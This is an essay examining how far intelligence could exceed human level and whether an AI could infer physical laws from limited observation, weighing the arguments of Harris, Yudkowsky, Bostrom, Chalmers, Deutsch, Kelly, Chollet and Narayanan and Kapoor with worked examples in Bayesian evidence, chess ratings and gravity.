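# How far intelligence can go beyond the human level, and whether an AI could work out the laws of physics from observation alone

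## What is being asked about intelligence and about physics

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Two claims recur in arguments about what such a system could do. The first, which the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris popularized in a 2016 TED talk, is that humans do not stand "on the peak of intelligence or anywhere near it" (as reported in Davey, 2016, *Sam Harris TED Talk*). The second comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He wrote in *That Alien Message*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

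It's quite possible for Harris to be right and Yudkowsky wrong, because a more capable mind doesn't add evidence to a given recording, and at some point there may be nothing left to extract. People often join the two questions because scientific talent looks like a way of getting more out of the same evidence. Astronomers had puzzled over an oddity in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it, and he had no better data than they did. His success makes it seem that a mind far beyond his might need only a small part of the data.

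### What "unbounded" can mean

IQ can't show whether intelligence has a ceiling, because it only ranks people against each other. Test designers set the average at 100 and, in the United States, commonly set the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 160 indicates how rare such a score is but not how much higher intelligence could go. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) sought an absolute measure that would apply equally well to a human, a dog or a program. They wrote that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In the formal version, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and a numerical reward. Its score in that environment is its expected total reward, and its intelligence is a weighted sum of its scores over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

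In this report, the ceiling of intelligence means the highest level of ability that any physically possible system could reach. Someone who says that intelligence is "unbounded" might mean any of four things about this ceiling.

The weakest claim is that nobody knows where the ceiling on intelligence is. This is true, but it's compatible with a ceiling just above the best humans. Harris claims that the ceiling lies far above us, which needs positive evidence, such as tasks on which machines already beat people by a wide margin.

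A much stronger claim is that intelligence has no ceiling, so that for any level of ability some possible system exceeds it. This is false by construction on Legg and Hutter's measure, because an idealised agent called AIXI gets the maximum score. No computer could run AIXI, so the ceiling for physical systems is presumably lower. But the existence of a ceiling is very little evidence against the weaker claim that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky complains that when people hear that a quantity has a bound, they assume the bound is of a familiar size, even though the power output of a supernova is also bounded.

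Finally, someone might mean that a higher ceiling would matter in practice, which doesn't follow from any of the other claims. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence playing against them could only draw. Even if we knew exactly where the ceiling was, we would still have to examine the tasks people care about to find out how many are like this.

The idea of a ceiling on intelligence also assumes that abilities line up on one scale, which some researchers reject. The psychologist Anne Anastasi, whom Legg and Hutter quote, regarded intelligence as a composite of several functions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, argues that even human intelligence isn't general. According to the paper, evolution fitted people to the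 tasks that survival required, and we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, who is bad at chess compared with programs that aren't particularly hard to write.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that under real constraints humans can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Whoever is right, the chess example seems to me to support Harris, at least on narrow tasks, because if humans are specialists, other systems could be much better than them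 outside their specialities.

There is some data on whether machine ability follows a single scale. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes an analysis in which Krakauer treated 39 AI models as test subjects and 14 benchmarks as the test battery. Until early 2024, one common factor explained up to 92% of the differences between the models' scores. That share fell to roughly 64% once models specialised for reasoning appeared, and gains on reasoning benchmarks came with losses on execution benchmarks. The paper interprets this as a sign of growing specialisation, which seems fair. But 64% is still a large share for one factor, so "more intelligent" keeps a rough meaning for these systems, though claims about how far ability can go are better supported when they name a task.

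### From falling bodies to deep laws

The meaning of "the laws of physics" is just as flexible, as gravity shows. Galileo rolled balls down an inclined plane and found that the distance a body travels from rest grows as the square of the time, which means that its acceleration is constant (*Equivalence Principles, Spacetime Structure and the Cosmic Connection*, 2015). This was an experiment, in which someone deliberately changes one thing and holds other factors fixed to see what follows. A ramp slows the motion enough to time it, and the experimenter can change the slope and keep the same ball, or change the ball and keep the same slope. Observation means recording what happens without acting on it, as a camera pointed at an apple does. It can still reveal a great deal. Astronomers cannot move Mercury, but they found the flaw in its predicted orbit by watching it.

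Isaac Newton's theory, published in 1687, covers both the ramp and the planets. Any two bodies attract each other with a force that doubles if either mass doubles and falls to a quarter if they are twice as far apart:

$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}$$

Here $M$ and $m$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant of nature. Since force equals mass times acceleration, the mass of the falling body cancels, and everything dropped at the same place accelerates equally if air resistance is negligible. Space and time are a fixed background in this theory, and gravity acts instantly over any distance.

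General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, has no gravitational force. Matter and energy curve spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time, and freely falling bodies follow the straightest paths that the curvature allows. The field equations, as they appear in *Experimental Tests of Gravitational Theory* (2024), set curvature on the left equal to matter and energy on the right:

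$$R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2} R\, g_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\, T_{\mu\nu}$$

Damour (2005), in *Experimental Tests of Gravitational Theory*, notes that general relativity can be defined without curved geometry, as the unique consistent local theory of a particular kind of massless field. A physicist who never thought about geometry could therefore, in principle, arrive at it.

Newton's theory and general relativity nearly agree for slow bodies in weak gravity. Their disagreement depends on the ratio $GM/rc^2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, and on the square of the body's speed as a fraction of $c$. The ratio is less than a billionth at the Earth's surface and about two millionths at the Sun's. Even so, Mercury's elliptical orbit rotates about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and general relativity accounts for the difference.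 The two theories also predict different values for the bending and delay of light near the Sun. Solar-system tests of all three effects agree with general relativity, according to *Experimental tests of gravitational theory* (2002).

Constant acceleration is an *effective law*, accurate within a limited range. *Building light nuclei from neutrons, protons, and pions* gives a neat account of how it breaks down. The school formula for the energy needed to raise a mass $m$ to a height $h$ is $mgh$, where $g$ is the acceleration at the ground. Newton's law turns that formula into the first term of a series, with $R$ for the Earth's radius:

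$$\Delta U = mgh\left(1 - \frac{h}{R} + \frac{h^2}{R^2} - \cdots\right)$$

The first correction is about 16 parts per million at the top of a 100-metre tower and about 6% at a height of 400 kilometres. At the height of a geostationary satellite, the series doesn't converge.

A *deep law* covers phenomena far beyond those used to infer it, as general relativity does. Depth is a matter of degree. *Introduction to Effective Field Theories in QCD* compares nature to an onion, in which the school formula for an apple near the ground approximates Newton's law of gravity, and Newton's law approximates general relativity. General relativity may itself be an approximation. Burgess (2009), in *Effective Theories and Modifications of Gravity*, describes arguments that it needs modification at very small distances, very large ones, or both.

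*MOND*, a review of a proposed change to Newtonian dynamics, illustrates this with a parable about creatures confined to the Earth's surface under permanent cloud. They would measure $g$, find it the same everywhere they looked, and take it for a constant of nature. Their measurements would be accurate, but they couldn't see the planets, whose motions show that $g$ depends on the mass and radius of the Earth.

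### Measuring evidence in bits

How much data does it take to find a law? Bayesian updating gives the question a precise form. A reasoner starts with a *prior* for each hypothesis, meaning the probability it has before the data come in. On seeing the data $D$, the reasoner multiplies each prior by the probability of seeing $D$ if that hypothesis $H$ were true, then rescales so that the probabilities again sum to one:

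$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Suppose there are eight candidate laws, each with probability 1/8, and a yes-or-no measurement for which four predict "yes" and four predict "no". If the result is "yes", the probability of each law that predicted "no" drops to zero, and that of each remaining law rises to 1/4. The measurement has provided one bit of evidence because it halved the number of possible laws. Two more measurements that each split the remaining laws evenly would leave only one.

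Most evidence shifts the odds without ruling anything out. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a lottery with 131,115,985 tickets and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket but for only a quarter of losing ones. A beep multiplies the odds in a ticket's favour by four, which is two bits of evidence. If fourteen independent boxes all beep for a ticket, they provide 28 bits, and the odds that it's the winner are about 2 to 1. Reducing the chance of error below 1% takes about 34 bits.

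These are not the bits on a hard drive. A video file may hold many millions of stored bits, but most of them repeat one another, and many have no bearing on gravity. The file size does set an upper limit. One additional stored bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, as Yudkowsky says in *That Alien Message*. (A surprising value can eliminate far more than half, but surprising values are rare, and the average comes out at half or less.)

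The other ingredient is the prior, and one way to set it is by simplicity. The *description length* of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A thousand binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can be printed by a very short program, "write 01 five hundred times". A thousand digits from coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program that saves ten bits or more. Description length depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, and no procedure can compute it for every string.

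To turn description length into a prior, halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit that it takes to write down. Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of prediction, does this for every computable hypothesis at once and then updates on the data. With such a prior, a law that takes 30 bits to state starts at roughly one in a billion, and needs about 30 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Legg and Hutter use the same weighting in their measure of intelligence, so that simple environments count for more:

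$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, $K(\mu)$ is the environment's description length, and $V$ is the agent's expected reward in that environment.

### Three grades of "deriving" a law

Saying that a machine "derived" general relativity could mean that it listed the theory among possible hypotheses, ranked it first, or knew it well enough to act on it.

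A program that prints every possible formula in order of length will eventually print Einstein's equations without using any observations, so listing the right law is an achievement only when the list is short enough for someone to work through. Yudkowsky's falling-apple claim is about listing, since he wrote that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" next to Newtonian mechanics. Ranking a law first means giving it more probability than any rival, but that probability can still be very low. With fifty plausible candidates, the top one might have 5%.

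Philosophers of science have long made a related distinction between conceiving a hypothesis and testing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces it to the nineteenth century and especially to William Whewell, who in 1840 divided discovery into three parts: having a "happy thought", using it to bind the known facts together, and verifying it. Whewell held that no rule could produce the happy thought, and many twentieth-century philosophers concluded that they should study only the testing.

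In *Einstein's Arrogance*, another essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that this miscounts the evidence. Singling out one correct hypothesis from a hundred million takes at least 27 bits of evidence, whether or not the scientist is aware of having it. A test with a one-in-a-million chance of a false positive provides only about 20 bits and would leave a hundred candidates. So when Einstein first thought of the right equations, he must already have had enough evidence to pick them out, and probably much more. By this reasoning, his confidence in the theory was reasonable. Asked in 1919 what he would do if the eclipse observations went against him, Einstein said that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

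I think this count of the evidence needed is right for a reasoner who reliably finds true laws, but it's weaker as an inference about Einstein because it starts from a known success. Plenty of theorists have felt equally certain of equations that failed. If 20 bits of evidence leave a hundred candidates, and a hundred theorists each pick a different one, one of them will be right by luck.

Raising a law's probability from even odds to 99% takes only about seven more bits of evidence, but that evidence has to distinguish the law from its remaining rivals. Data that are equally probable under Newton's theory and Einstein's don't change the odds between the two, however many recordings there are.

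Which physical laws someone needs to know, and how certainly, depends on what they are trying to do. A builder who wants to know how hard a dropped brick will land needs $g$ but no deeper theory of gravity. Designers of satellite navigation need relativity, because without a correction the satellites' clocks would gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time.

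## The argument that intelligence can go far beyond the human level

Harris's claim that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence was part of a short argument about AI. In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, he argues that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible must find something wrong with one of three assumptions.

Harris begins with the claim that "intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems." He considers this a little more than an assumption, because machines already outperform people at some narrow tasks, and because human brains are made of atoms and can think flexibly about many subjects. The laws of physics therefore allow general intelligence in matter, and it would be surprising if only living tissue could have it.

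Next, he assumes that we will keep improving our machines. We have every reason to, since intelligence either produces what we value or protects it. He thinks only a catastrophe such as a nuclear war could stop us for good. He adds that the speed of improvement doesn't matter, since "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone." Taken literally, this is wrong, because a machine that gains half a point this year, a quarter of a point next year, an eighth the year after, and so on, will improve forever without gaining a whole point. Brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but a particular line of machines could still level off below it.

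These two assumptions lead, at best, to a machine as intelligent as a person. Harris goes further with his claim about the peak, which he calls the crucial insight. He asks the audience to picture a spectrum of intelligence with the mathematician John von Neumann at one end, then "you and me", then a chicken. He finds it "overwhelmingly likely" that the spectrum extends much further than we currently conceive.

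The spectrum helps us imagine greater intelligence, but it is weak evidence that such intelligence is possible, because the distance from a chicken to von Neumann doesn't show how much room there is above him. The gap between von Neumann and other people is better evidence. His brain had the same basic design as theirs and used about as much energy, but he astonished some of the best mathematicians and physicists of his time. If ordinary human variation can make that much difference, it would be a strange coincidence if the most intelligent person so far had reached the physical limit. The physicist David Deutsch and the writer Kevin Kelly, who have both debated the subject with Harris, reject the idea of a long scale of intelligence above us.

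### From equal to better

Harris later gave another argument that AI would exceed the human level. In *Consciousness, Free Will, Psychedelics, AI, UFOs, and Meaning*, a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he again listed three assumptions, but replaced the one about the peak with the assumption that some ways of building superhuman machines would be bad for us. He argued that the machines would be superhuman because human-level AI is a "mirage". A phone already beats everyone at arithmetic, and nobody would give a general AI a worse calculator than a phone's. The first machine to match us at everything else would therefore be ahead of us overall.

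Harris, in *Is AI aligned with our human interests?*, repeats this argument and says that a truly general system wouldn't get worse at one skill by getting better at another. The benchmark results in the previous section, where gains in reasoning came with losses in execution, suggest that real systems do face such trade-offs. But the argument doesn't need this claim, because no human is the best at everything. A machine that only equalled the best mathematician, lawyer and programmer would have a real advantage in breadth over every individual who has ever lived, though it might never prove a theorem that was beyond the best mathematician.

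Chess provides evidence about depth. Strong club players have a rating of around 1800, and the highest rating that any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best programs are above 3600, according to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. The standard rating formula converts a gap of 718 points into an expected score per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half:

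$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{718/400}} \approx 0.016$$

Carlsen at his best could therefore expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. The figure is rough because programs' ratings come mainly from games against one another. Still, people have studied chess under roughly the modern rules for five centuries, and the best of them are far weaker than the best programs.

Harris expects many other abilities to follow. He told Fridman that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became the best chess player in the world after, as he recalled, about four hours of playing against itself, and he imagined the same happening to our hundred favourite mental abilities. But chess suits machines unusually well, because a computer can simulate the whole game, play itself millions of times and determine with certainty who won each time. Mathematics shares some of these features, since a program can check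 a formal proof. It's much harder to say what counts as success in drafting a constitution, so we can't assume that machines' margin over humans in chess will carry over to other abilities.

### Why a brain is an unlikely place for the ceiling

Biology supplies a stronger argument than Harris's spectrum. Many limits on human intelligence exist because a brain has to grow inside an animal, so they would not apply to a machine.

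An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, which is less than a typical laptop charger supplies. It makes up about a fiftieth of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its resting energy, and our ancestors had to find enough food to supply that energy. A baby's head must also fit through the mother's pelvis. Human babies are born with brains less than a third of their adult size and depend on others for years. Some anthropologists think that the mother's energy supply, rather than her pelvis, determines when birth happens. In either case, the limit comes from pregnancy and has no obvious connection with how intelligent a physical system can be.

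Neurons are also slow. They typically fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at up to about 120 metres per second, while light in an optical fibre travels more than a million times faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that anything a person does in under a second can involve only about a hundred sequential neural steps. The brain compensates by carrying out a huge number of operations at once, which works well for recognising a face but badly for long division, where each step depends on the one before.

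A data centre can fill several buildings, draw many millions of watts and send signals at close to the speed of light. But removing the brain's limits on size, power and signal speed only helps if those limits were holding intelligence back. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as we do, most of them in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, and sperm whales have brains more than five times as heavy as ours. Neither species does algebra, so extra tissue is of little use without the right organisation. Larger artificial neural networks trained on more data have generally performed better, which suggests that size matters a lot once the organisation is suitable, although nobody knows how long the improvement will continue.

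Bostrom also argues that humans are probably close to the least intelligent kind of creature that could have built a civilisation. If intelligence rose slowly over evolutionary time and civilisation needs some minimum level of it, the first species to reach that minimum would start building a civilisation long before evolution could make it much more intelligent. We are the first such species on Earth. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and farming is only about 12,000 years old, which is too little time for evolution to have redesigned the brain.

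The same dates cause a problem for this argument. If our species had the necessary brains 300,000 years ago, it spent more than nine-tenths of its existence without farms or cities. Perhaps civilisation also required a stable climate, larger populations or enough inherited knowledge. In that case, evolution could have brought our ancestors close to the limit of what an ape's body can support long before farming began. Bostrom's timing argument makes it less likely that human intelligence is the maximum, but it provides little evidence about how much higher the maximum is. The biological limits are better evidence of that, because even the best possible ape would still have a small, slow brain powered by food.

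Software has further advantages that don't depend on the quality of any single mind. When von Neumann died in 1957, his abilities were lost, and every new mathematician has to spend about twenty years learning what earlier ones knew. If a program reached his level, its owners could run as many copies as they had computers for, and each copy would start with everything the original had learned. Engineers could also change one component, test the result and restore the old version if the change did harm, which nobody can do with a living brain.

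### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Harris argues mostly from speed. In the TED talk, he imagines a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He says electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so the machine should think a million times faster than the team and do 20,000 years of human-level work in one week (a million weeks is about 19,165 years). He also says a six-month lead over the competition would be worth 500,000 years, which follows from the same factor.

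Speed has remained central to his case. In the podcast episode *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, Harris (2026) asked the technology ethicist Tristan Harris how their conversation would go if one of them had two weeks to think about each reply in the time the other took to say a sentence. At a million times human speed, two weeks of thought takes 1.2 seconds, about as long as a short sentence. In *Is AI aligned with our human interests?* he imagined the ten smartest people working a billion times faster, so that they would do 32 years of work in every second. The arithmetic is also correct (a billion seconds is 31.7 years), but he gives no reason for making the factor a thousand times larger than in the TED talk.

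A million is a fair estimate of how much faster electronic components are than the brain's, but it's doubtful that a computer would think faster by the same factor. A thought may take a computer far more steps in sequence than it takes a brain, which does so much of its work in parallel. Present chatbots run on chips that perform billions of steps a second, but they typically produce only tens or hundreds of words a second, while a person speaks two or three. That makes them perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than a speaker. Better hardware could raise that figure, but not necessarily to a million.

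Even if the machine really were a million times faster, it would not necessarily be a million times more capable. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this point in 1993 by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

Even a mind that can use the extra time may gain little from it. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility has to do about 35 times as much work for each additional move it looks ahead, counting White's and Black's moves separately. Running a million times faster would let it see slightly less than four moves further. The best programs do much better because they have learned which moves to ignore, which is an improvement in quality rather than speed.

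Harris's comparison to 20,000 years of progress is also misleading because that progress took more than thinking. Billions of people have taken part in it since the hunters of the last ice age, and they spent much of the time handling materials, building instruments and seeing what happened. A week of very fast thinking would include hardly any of this, so the comparison makes it too easy to imagine the machine making all of that progress in a week.

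Adding more copies of a mind also has limits. A thousand copies of a good mathematician could work on a thousand problems at once, which for many purposes would be as valuable as one more intelligent mathematician. They would be less useful for a single proof in which each step depends on the last. Because they share one education, they would also tend to make the same mistakes and overlook the same ideas.

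Of the three forms, quality matters most to whether some thoughts are permanently out of human reach. It also has the least direct evidence, because nobody has met a mind that exceeds ours as much as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's. Bostrom argues that each form could lead to the others, since a fast enough or large enough group of human-level researchers could eventually design a mind of higher quality. If he is right, the case for a vastly superior machine depends on how well intelligence can be used to create more intelligence.

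### What could block the step to "far beyond"

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity could design a better machine than any person could, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The new machine could then design an even better one. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), turned Good's idea into an argument with three premises: AI of at least human level will exist; if it does, AI more intelligent than any human will follow; and if that exists, AI far beyond the human level will follow too. By "far beyond" he means at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

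Chalmers's argument for getting from human-level AI to something better relies on an "extendible method", a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve. Having children isn't extendible, because parents can produce human-level intelligence without knowing how to produce more. Copying someone's brain neuron by neuron might not be extendible either, if the engineers didn't understand what they had copied. Machine learning looks much more promising, since engineers have repeatedly improved it with better algorithms, more data and bigger computers. Together with Harris's point about calculators, this makes a good case that machines can surpass us.

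Getting far beyond us requires a further premise that Harris never states. Each gain in intelligence must bring at least a proportional gain in the ability to design the next system. Suppose that every generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more capable. After 25 generations, the machines are almost eleven times as capable as the first. Now suppose that the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before:

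$$1.10 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.21$$

These machines also improve in every generation, but never get more than about 21% above their starting point. Both scenarios are consistent with everything in Harris's talk, including his claim that we will keep making progress.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind and two related obstacles. Intelligence far above ours might be impossible, or it might be possible but we might have no way to start moving towards it. He replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop close to an upper bound. This reply is convincing, given the constraints on brains. Against diminishing returns, he points out that small differences in ability can have huge effects on what people design. For example, Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than the average person, but his work led to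 the computer.

The Turing example is weaker than it looks, because Alonzo Church, another mathematician, independently reached an equivalent account of computation in the same year, 1936. This suggests that the state of mathematics at the time contributed a lot to the discovery. There is also evidence of diminishing returns in research. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies kept hiring more researchers. AI could supply its own additional researchers by running more copies, so harder problems needn't stop progress, but each improvement has to add enough research capacity to offset the greater difficulty of the next.

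Chalmers also accepts that machines could become much better at designing machines without becoming much better at the things we care about, such as medicine or physics. A disaster might also stop the process, or people might decide not to continue it. In his reply to critics, Chalmers (2012) still expected superintelligent systems within centuries unless specific conditions like these prevented them.

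These arguments don't show that intelligence can increase without limit. Gains of 10% can't continue forever on a scale with a maximum, such as Legg and Hutter's, and physics limits how much computation any machine can do. Harris claims only that the "horizon of cognition" lies far beyond what we know, although he ends the talk by saying that we are building "some sort of god".

Claims about the size of the gap go beyond the evidence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warning of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field." That number has no meaning on any existing measure of intelligence, and nothing could be a thousand times better than people in fields where they already perform almost perfectly.

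## The argument that little of importance lies above the human level

If people are already close to the best possible performance at most of what they care about, machines could overtake us, as Harris expects, without it mattering much. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can understand.

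### Can anything be beyond our understanding?

Deutsch starts from the fact that a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, if it has enough time and storage. He argued in 1985 that a universal computer could also simulate any finite physical system. Brains are physical systems, and so are alien and artificial minds. Whatever happens in such a mind when it understands something is therefore a computation, and a person with enough paper and time could carry it out. On this view, one mind's hardware can be better than another's only in speed and memory, and we could eventually follow the thoughts of any mind.

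The argument's weak point is that carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that he writes sensible answers to questions in Chinese. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand might likewise get the right output without knowing why it was right. Deutsch also argues that if another mind could explain things we could never grasp, part of the world would be inexplicable to us, and that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural. That's a good reason not to give up on a hard problem, but I don't think it shows that we can solve every problem.

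The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky think some things will always be beyond human understanding. McGinn argued in 1989 that a kind of mind can be "cognitively closed" to a property, meaning that its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are closed to electrons. McGinn believes humans are closed to the property of the brain that produces consciousness, because we observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through our senses. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which our minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they aren't. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. Our minds are biological too, and Chomsky argues that the built-in structure that makes language easy for a child must put other things out of reach.

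Deutsch can reply that humans crossed a threshold that rats never reached. People understand quantum mechanics, even though it was no use to our ancestors. But this doesn't rule out closure, since a truth we couldn't conceive of would never appear on our list of unsolved problems. If closure is real, it supports Harris's argument, because a machine built differently might not have our blind spots, although one trained on human writing might inherit some of them.

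Harris and Deutsch discussed this in *Surviving the Cosmos*, a 2015 episode of Harris's podcast. Harris's argument doesn't depend on closure being real, because Deutsch already grants that machines could have more speed and memory, and these can be decisive. The fastest supercomputers do about $10^{18}$ operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 billion years to match one second of that, more than twice the age of the universe. Nobody could live long enough to follow an explanation with that many steps, even if they could follow it in principle.

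Deutsch answers that people can use the same hardware to extend their own thinking. We already do this with arithmetic. But a person still has to take in the results, and can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once. Someone negotiating with a much faster mind also can't ask it to wait.

The same disagreement lay behind LeCun and Hassabis's argument over whether human intelligence is general. In December 2025 LeCun replied to Hassabis that they mostly disagreed about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything a Turing machine can, but said they would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems.

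To show how specialised we are, LeCun used the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible signals. A visual task that sorts these signals into "yes" and "no" is one of

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

possible functions. A few quadrillion bits are enough to describe the brain's wiring, so a brain can carry out only a vanishingly small share of them. The count is right, but it tells us nothing about how much room there is above humans. Nearly all of these functions are patternless tables that nobody would ever want to compute, and a computer the size of the Moon would also miss nearly all of them. What matters is how efficient people are on tasks that somebody cares about.

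### Is there one direction called "smarter"?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". For example, squirrels remember where they have buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Kelly expects engineers to build many kinds of minds, each better than humans at some things and worse at others, because every design involves trade-offs.

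If abilities were independent, he would have a strong case. Suppose there are ten of them, and we pick two minds at random. The chance that the first beats the second at all ten is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

People who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, though, and Krakauer's analysis of benchmark scores suggests that this is still largely true of AI models. Engineers can also choose minds deliberately. If one program is best at law and another at chess, they can build a system that sends each problem to the better program. The combined system costs more to run, but being good at chess doesn't have to make it worse at law.

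Kelly was a guest on Harris's podcast in 2017. I think Harris has the stronger argument, and it doesn't depend much on measuring intelligence on a single scale. A machine that beat us at every ability on a list would be ahead of us however the abilities were weighted. A machine that beat us at only some of them could still be dangerous if those included strategy and hacking.

### Is ability in the brain at all?

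François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a different objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive even a few days. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities. Most people with extremely high IQs achieve nothing remarkable, while the physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of only 126. Chollet concluded that most of our intelligence is stored outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain in the same surroundings wouldn't achieve much more.

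The best reply, made by Yudkowsky and others, is to compare different brains in the same surroundings. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. She was ahead of him at some physical tasks, but she never learned to speak. How much a brain gains from culture depends on how much it can absorb. Feynman's score is also weak evidence, because IQ tests are bad at telling apart people near the top. His score probably reflects this limit of the test more than it shows that intelligence matters little in physics.

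Chollet's argument has also become harder to apply to machines since 2017. Companies now train language models on a large part of what people have written, so the models start with much of the culture that he thought an isolated machine would lack. They still lack laboratories, colleagues and legal authority unless somebody provides them, which limits what a clever machine could do alone, just as it would limit a clever person.

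### Narayanan and Kapoor's claim

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that human ability depends on culture and tools, but they have drawn testable predictions from this view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people with AI to help them.

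Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are limited mainly by speed. They say this is why machines dominate chess, where a human working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They think speed is irrelevant in most other areas, and that where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the rest. They therefore expect AI to far outperform humans at relatively few real-world tasks. They think trained humans are already close to the "irreducible error" in many others, meaning the error that no forecaster or persuader could remove because the outcome is partly random.

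Forecasting shows what this means. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance of an event is $p$ and a forecaster says $q$, the average score is

$$p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

Skill can reduce only the second term. If the true chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, averages 0.21, and one who says 60% averages 0.22. The scores are close because luck accounts for most of both, but the difference can still be worth a lot of money. Someone who could keep buying bets at 60 cents that paid a dollar 70% of the time would earn an average of almost 17% on each bet.

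Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

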